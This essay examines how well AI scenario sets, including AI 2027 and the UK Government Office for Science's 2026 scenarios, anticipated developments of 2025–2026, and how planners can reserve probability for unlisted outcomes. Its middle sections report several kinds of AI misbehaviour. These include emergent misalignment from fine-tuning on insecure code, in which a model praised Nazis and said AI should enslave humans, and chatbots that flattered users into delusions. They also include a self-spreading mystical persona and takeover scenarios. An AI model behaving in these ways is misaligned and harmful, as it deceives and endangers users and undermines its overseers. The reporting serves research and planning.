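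Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* applies Stanford's argument to philosophy. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their views, so by the same reasoning people shouldn't believe Stanford's own philosophical conclusion either. An argument that casts doubt on so much gives little guidance about which beliefs to drop. But a planner can accept a more modest version and keep using the list of scenarios while holding some resources in reserve in case it's wrong.

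One argument older than Stanford's is that many successful theories turned out to be false, so current ones probably will too. Chakravartty (2007) thinks a good answer to it would also deal with Stanford's. A common answer is to trust only the parts of a theory that its success depended on. Planners can do something similar by favouring policies whose value doesn't depend on which scenario happens. For example, requiring companies to report serious accidents is useful whatever kind of AI causes them.

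### Why evidence doesn't settle the catch-all

Bayes' rule can't correct a planner's rough probability for "something else" unless the planner knows how likely the evidence would be if "something else" were true. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in a discussion published in 1962, which a statistics blog reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). His colleague Leonard Savage favoured a catch-all much like Kaplan and Garrick's, which he called "something else", and thought its probability would usually be very small. Barnard asked how likely a penny was to come up heads given "something else", which nobody knows.

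Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, was content to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε and continue with the listed ones. Mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny. Barnard replied that the probability could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

Wenmackers and Romeijn write τ for the starting probability of the catch-all and x for the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. If L is the average probability of the evidence under the listed hypotheses, weighted by how likely each was at the start, Bayes' rule gives

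P(other | evidence) = τx / (τx + (1 − τ)L)

In their example, a food inspector assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and 20 per cent in one that doesn't. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The chance of this is 10⁻¹⁰ in a careful kitchen and 0.00032 in a careless one. If she considered the two equally likely at first, L is 0.00016, and she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as likely as the careful one.

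Suppose she had also reserved 5 per cent for "something else". That share would fall to about 0.03 per cent if x is one in a million and rise to 99.7 per cent if x is 1. She can't choose between these values of x without some idea of what the something else might be.

Then she realises that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she starts again with equal probabilities for all three explanations, contaminated strips end up at 99.97 per cent. The careless kitchen, which had looked almost certain, falls to 0.03 per cent, though it's still three million times as likely as the careful one. Similarly, evidence can show that one AI scenario is much better than another even when both are badly wrong.

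The inspector did have a warning, because five positives were very unlikely under both of her original explanations. Planners could likewise watch for developments that fit none of their scenarios. But a low probability alone doesn't show a bad fit, since any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance. They would need to decide beforehand what would count as a bad fit.

When somebody thinks of a new scenario, a planner can take its probability out of the catch-all, "something else". Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss the philosopher John Earman's objection that later theories would then get smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts at 20 per cent and each new scenario takes half of what remains, only 2.5 per cent is left after three additions. The planner has become more confident that the list is complete after being surprised three times, which is surely the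 wrong lesson. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all without a number, but that doesn't help a planner who has to decide how much probability to reserve for it.

### How much to keep back

A planner can still estimate how often earlier scenario sets missed developments, at a level of detail that suits the decision. The estimate should come from a fair count and have a wide range around it. Given the invented count of 6 misses in 20, an institution that assigned only a 1 per cent probability to unlisted developments would need a very good reason to think its new scenarios were so much better.

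The estimate is most useful for several developments together. Applying the rule of succession ten times in a row, the chance that none of the next ten developments is missing from the set is

15/22 × 16/23 × … × 24/31 ≈ 0.04

That leaves a 96 per cent chance of at least one miss. If all ten developments came from one system, so that the scenarios contained either all of them or none, the chance would be 32 per cent. Either number would justify keeping some money and staff free for a development that isn't in the plan. But neither would help a safety researcher decide what to study, because a new board-game program and a new kind of weapon each count as one miss.

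## How complete are the scenario sets in use in 2026?

Planners can't use a probability for unlisted developments to locate the gaps in their lists. To find the gaps, someone has to compare the scenario sets in use with events. Four recent sets cover most of the current approaches: a detailed story, a government's planning scenarios, an international organisation's baseline and a list of forecasting questions.

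### Four recent sets

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that programs as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. By December it has one that is much better than the best human at every mental task. The story splits in October 2027 into two endings, one where the company races on and one where it slows down.

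Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But 2027 was only the year they thought most likely, and their median estimates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for specific hypotheses. The set is therefore detailed but covers a narrow range.

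The Government Office for Science published its current scenarios in June 2026 so that British officials could test policies against them. The five scenarios cover three speeds of progress. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most mental tasks. In Take-Off, it beats experts at virtually all mental tasks and has hidden goals that its developers did not intend. These scenarios replaced the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it had prepared in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

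*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to give governments a baseline for analysing AI's effects. According to a summary on the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page, the scenarios range from stalled to accelerated development, and the work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Because the scenarios differ mainly in pace, they are better suited to asking how soon something will happen than what else might happen.

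The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked questions whose answers can be checked later. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI or other dangers. They made forecasts, then tried to change one another's minds. The questions ranged from AI test scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100. In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts about AI, on topics including mathematics, electricity use and companionship.

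### Five developments of 2025 and 2026

The table compares how the two collections with the fullest narratives handled five developments. "Misdated" means the collection got the date wrong, and "absent" means it left the development out. The British scenarios came out after most of these developments had begun, so "listed" deserves less credit there than it would in a forecast.

| Development | *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Government Office for Science (June 2026) |
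|---|---|---|
| AI solves many famous open problems in mathematics | Underweighted: training uses "math and coding problems that have a clear answer" | Misdated: AI will "far outperform experts" in mathematics by 2030 |
| American companies widely adopt Chinese open-weight models | Absent: OpenBrain's rivals merely include "an open-weights model" | Underweighted: Chinese systems are "the default stack outside the US and Europe" |
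| AI companies' revenue soars | Misdated: "$35B" for the leading company in 2026 | Listed, without an amount: "sustained multi-fold rates" of growth |
| Training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave broadly | Absent: "other kinds of distortion and subversion" are probably missing | Absent: fine-tuning "can also easily remove any safeguards" |
| Chatbots encourage delusions, and some users form a movement around them | Absent: "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" | Underweighted: AI companions harm "social trust and psychological wellbeing" |

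Mathematics is the clearest case of something happening early. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This counts against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

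In the British scenarios, AI is much better than experts at mathematics by 2030, but only at the middle and fast speeds of progress. At the slow speed, the list of domains where AI outperforms experts covers software, cybersecurity and optimisation but does not include mathematics. The low end of the office's scale for 2030 is a system that supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In September 2026, three months after the scenarios came out, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem. So in two of the five scenarios, AI in 2030 is in one respect weaker than it already was in 2026.

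*AI 2027* is harder to grade. Its account of 2026 gives no hint of what happened to mathematics that year. But its AI systems surpass everyone at everything by the end of 2027, and a broad reading could count that as predicting the change in mathematics only a year late. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote mostly about programming because they wanted to know when AI would speed up AI research.

Both sets contain the elements of the second development but don't combine them. In November 2026, The Record reported on a study by two Republican House committee chairmen that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which anybody can download, run and modify. The models appealed mainly because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The Open Frontier scenario gives almost the same reasons for businesses to switch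 to open models, but in it Chinese systems become the default everywhere except the United States and Europe. By the time of the scenario, there had already been a clear hint that American companies would use them too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In *AI 2027*, AI technology moves from the United States to China. China has too few chips, merges its AI research into a single collective in 2026, and steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027. A security official who prepared for that scenario would have guarded American models against theft but had no particular reason to check whether American companies were downloading Chinese models.

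Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. The growth rates in the same account imply roughly $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, for a total of about $33 billion by the end of September. That is almost as much as *AI 2027* forecast for OpenBrain for the whole year. *AI 2027* anticipated the growth in revenue but underestimated it, even though its forecasters were widely thought to be extreme.

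### A surprise in the laboratory

*Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reported the fourth development. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't tell the user that it is insecure. Nothing in the examples concerned politics, ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes told people that AI should enslave humans, gave them dangerous advice or praised Nazis. It gave answers like this about 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did.

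A second experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The insecure answers were the same, but the user asked for them for a computer security class, and the model trained on them did not become broadly hostile. A plausible explanation is that the first set of examples taught the model to play a malicious character, which then answered all the other questions too. Janus's description of GPT as something that produces characters fits this explanation fairly well.

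The team also checked how surprising the result was, which researchers rarely do. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how expected each was. The respondents found the real results very surprising. Asking beforehand avoids the common problem of people claiming afterwards that they knew it all along, and the answers are much stronger evidence of an omission than a scenario's failure to mention the result.

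*AI 2027* came out two months later and describes how a model's goals go wrong in more detail than anything comparable in the older literature. In its account, training for difficult tasks gradually distorts a model's helpful character. For example, the model might come to treat honesty as less important than finishing the job. *AI 2027* says its list of distortions is probably incomplete, but a reader couldn't have predicted from this that fine-tuning a model on sloppy code might make it hostile to people. The British scenarios treat fine-tuning as a risk when somebody uses it to remove safeguards on purpose. Their evidence section describes ways that misalignment can arise by accident, such as a system chasing rewards in harmful ways or mimicking harmful patterns, but it doesn't mention that one narrow bad habit might spread to everything else a model does.

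### A surprise in the living room

The last development began three weeks after *AI 2027* came out. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Over the following months, journalists and doctors described people who had become convinced during long conversations with chatbots that they had made a great discovery, were being watched or had awakened a conscious machine. In October OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or around 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though many of them would have been ill anyway. Tech Policy Press reported a year later that eight American states had sued the company, partly over claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions. OpenAI has defended its safety measures.

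In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, Adele Lopez collected cases in which a chatbot took on a mystical character that talked about spirals and recursion. Users then posted its manifestos on Reddit, set up groups and shared prompts that brought out the same character in other people's chatbots. One name for this is "Spiralism". Nobody at the AI companies designed it, and there is little reason to think the models planned it, but a character that persuades its users to copy it will spread however it first appeared.

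Both sets included some elements of what happened. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, models tend to tell people what they want to hear, and 10 per cent of Americans consider an AI a close friend by mid-2027. They also expected the most extreme chatbot incidents to have ended by late 2025, though by this they meant unprompted hostility, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Flattery and friendship together turned out to be more harmful than hostility, but they had written about flattery mainly as something that would mislead researchers.

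The Government Office for Science had a year of news reports to draw on. Its evidence section mentions high-profile cases of harm to people who turned to AI for emotional support, and in two of its scenarios, young people depend on AI companions. These passages concern loneliness and lost social skills. The office doesn't mention delusions or groups of people who spread a chatbot's messages.

As early as 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a short editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought they might because talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a real person, even though the user knows it isn't one. As with language models before GPT-3, the prevailing sets omitted a possibility that was in print, in this case in a psychiatry journal that few AI forecasters read.

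### Too late, or not on the list

Most complaints about AI forecasts concern timing. The 2022 tournament gives the best numbers because participants had to state probabilities. In a 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute compared those probabilities with what AI had achieved. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each group had given to progress being at least as fast as it was.

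| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Expertise in AI evidently helped on these four questions, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all settled questions, including those not about AI. As with ChatGPT and the survey milestones, the four misses share a cause, since the same models did well on all the tests.

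The later panel made a similar mistake with better information. Its median expert gave AI roughly a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The experts knew about the Olympiad medals when the institute published their answers in late 2025, less than a year before it happened.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd estimated that they were already at $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most,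 but he too underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. He had predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of the year, and models reached 94 per cent by September.

Almost everyone's forecasts were too cautious, but there are exceptions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected research to move faster than it did, as their own grading of 2025 showed, though they underestimated revenue. The record therefore supports earlier dates only for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and more care about everything else.

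More importantly, Todd could score only the forecasts that somebody had made. Nobody gave a date for spiralism or Betley's result, so even accurate scoring can't count either against anyone. A forecaster could have predicted the timing of all four of the tournament's tests and of revenue perfectly without anticipating that a chatbot would tell people they are prophets.

The five developments stand out partly because they were surprising, and a fair count would include more successes. *AI 2027*, for example, correctly predicted that in 2025 coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat and make large changes on their own. But the type of error does seem to differ by subject. The two clearest omissions both concern how models behave and what people do with them. Where a number already existed to extrapolate, such as a test score or a company's revenue, the scenarios usually included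 the development but got the date wrong.

### Have the sets improved?

Today's forecasters have an advantage over Bostrom in 2014 because they start from existing systems, while he had to choose between routes to superintelligence that nobody had tried. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their scenario for 2025 and 2026 mostly on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test results, and warned that their uncertainty grew a lot after that. They also gave figures, so others can check their forecasts. Kokotajlo used roughly this method successfully in 2021, and it has kept working for technical matters.

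Institutions have also filled some old gaps. GO-Science left largely pleasant futures out of its 2023 scenarios because it wanted officials to have problems to solve. Its 2026 set adds one, Augmented Growth, in which AI is very capable, most people keep their jobs and safety research goes well. It also treats job losses separately from AI adoption, since a country can use a lot of AI without putting many people out of work.

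The basic framework changed very little, though, because the team reviewed the uncertainties it had chosen in 2023 and decided that they still captured the main ones. The team does recommend that officials test their plans against shocks, including events that nobody expects. But its example of an unexpected event is worldwide agreement on safety standards, which is just the far end of a scale that the scenarios already use, and it is much easier to think of a value that nobody had considered plausible than to think of a new scale.

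The sets are also less independent than they look. In *AI 2027*, officials worry that a six-month lead might "render an opponent blind and defenseless". In the British Take-Off scenario, even a small lead could "render an adversary blind and defenceless". In both, companies pay people to record themselves at work so that AI can learn from it, a memo about a disobedient model leaks, and American allies get only limited access. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD's paper, also advised on the British scenarios. There's nothing wrong with borrowing from a well-researched story, but when a planner finds the same future in several documents, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had worked separately.

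Scenario sets can also lose scenarios when people adapt them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption was sensible given where AI was heading, but it removed the only scenario in which open-weight models catch up with the rest. Hospitals might well want to run such models on their own computers.

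### One shared assumption

The sets are most alike in the route they assume AI will take. In the fast scenarios, companies train ever larger language models, improve them with reinforcement learning, and use them to automate AI research until the models surpass people. Steve Byrnes, who was among the first to think seriously about AGI from text prediction, believes this is wrong. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Many of them readily agree, when asked, that AI might change in some fundamental way first, but they answer every other question as though it won't.

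If he's right about that, most people's lists include a new kind of AI only under "something else". Byrnes has a fairly specific alternative in mind. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and his evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it uses more or less one general learning method. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, he concludes that there must be at least one powerful learning method that researchers haven't found.

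Byrnes illustrates the difference with robots. Many economists expect people to do the research that makes robots useful, and many AI researchers expect future AI to do it. Byrnes expects that neither will have to, because he thinks the new kind of AI will be able to pick up the controls of an unfamiliar robot and improve within hours, as a person can.

His numbers make this a separate scenario. He guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². OpenBrain's Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200,000 times as much. Byrnes also thinks getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions. He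 thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but without much confidence.

Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he answers the objection that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a breakthrough by now. He points to simple ideas that people overlooked for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that something can be hard to find without being complicated.

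Mathematicians and AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so that example now counts against him. The proof doesn't refute his point about simple ideas, but it strengthens another objection he had considered, that language models will find the new method themselves. He answered that they would be helpful research tools, much as search engines are, which was easier to believe in 2025. If a single graphics card is enough to test a new learning method, a company with thousands of AI agents could test a very large number of methods.

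Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, argues in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm to reach AGI wouldn't necessarily mean there is plenty of time. Many sceptics of language models assume it would. He says the big companies have had little reason to search hard for a new paradigm while making models bigger still works. If that stopped working, all of them could turn their researchers and computers to the search at once.

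This is a good reply to anyone who takes "it needs a new paradigm" to mean "not in my lifetime". It's less convincing as a reason to expect a short search, since nobody can say how hard an undiscovered idea is to find. Part of the disagreement is about whether anything is missing from the current approach. People learn permanently from each day's work, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Byrnes doubts that further training can turn a model that began by imitating text into one that keeps learning as people do. Others suspect that companies haven't tried very hard, because they replace their models every few months anyway. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes the gap within the existing approach in January 2027, when it starts updating its model's weights every day.

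Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new paradigm would not be reassuring, but their views imply different problems for planners. If the large companies find it and need their data centres to use it, existing scenarios mostly need later dates, and governments would still know whom to regulate. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people around the world could train a superintelligence, and he expects it to take over before anyone has put it to ordinary use. Rules for large data centres would then do little good, and nobody would have spent years using weaker versions, such as chatbots and clumsy agents, and learning how such systems go wrong.

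The Government Office for Science mentions new paradigms mainly as a reason why AGI might arrive well after 2030, though it adds that a breakthrough after a slow period might catch institutions off guard. But it scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on AI capability and on how widely people can access the best systems, and Byrnes's future would score near 5 on both. The 2023 set included a similar scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI. In 2026, because that scenario overlapped with another, the office merged it into Take-Off, which scores 5 for capability but only 2 for access. The change makes sense if the most powerful AI will always be expensive to train.
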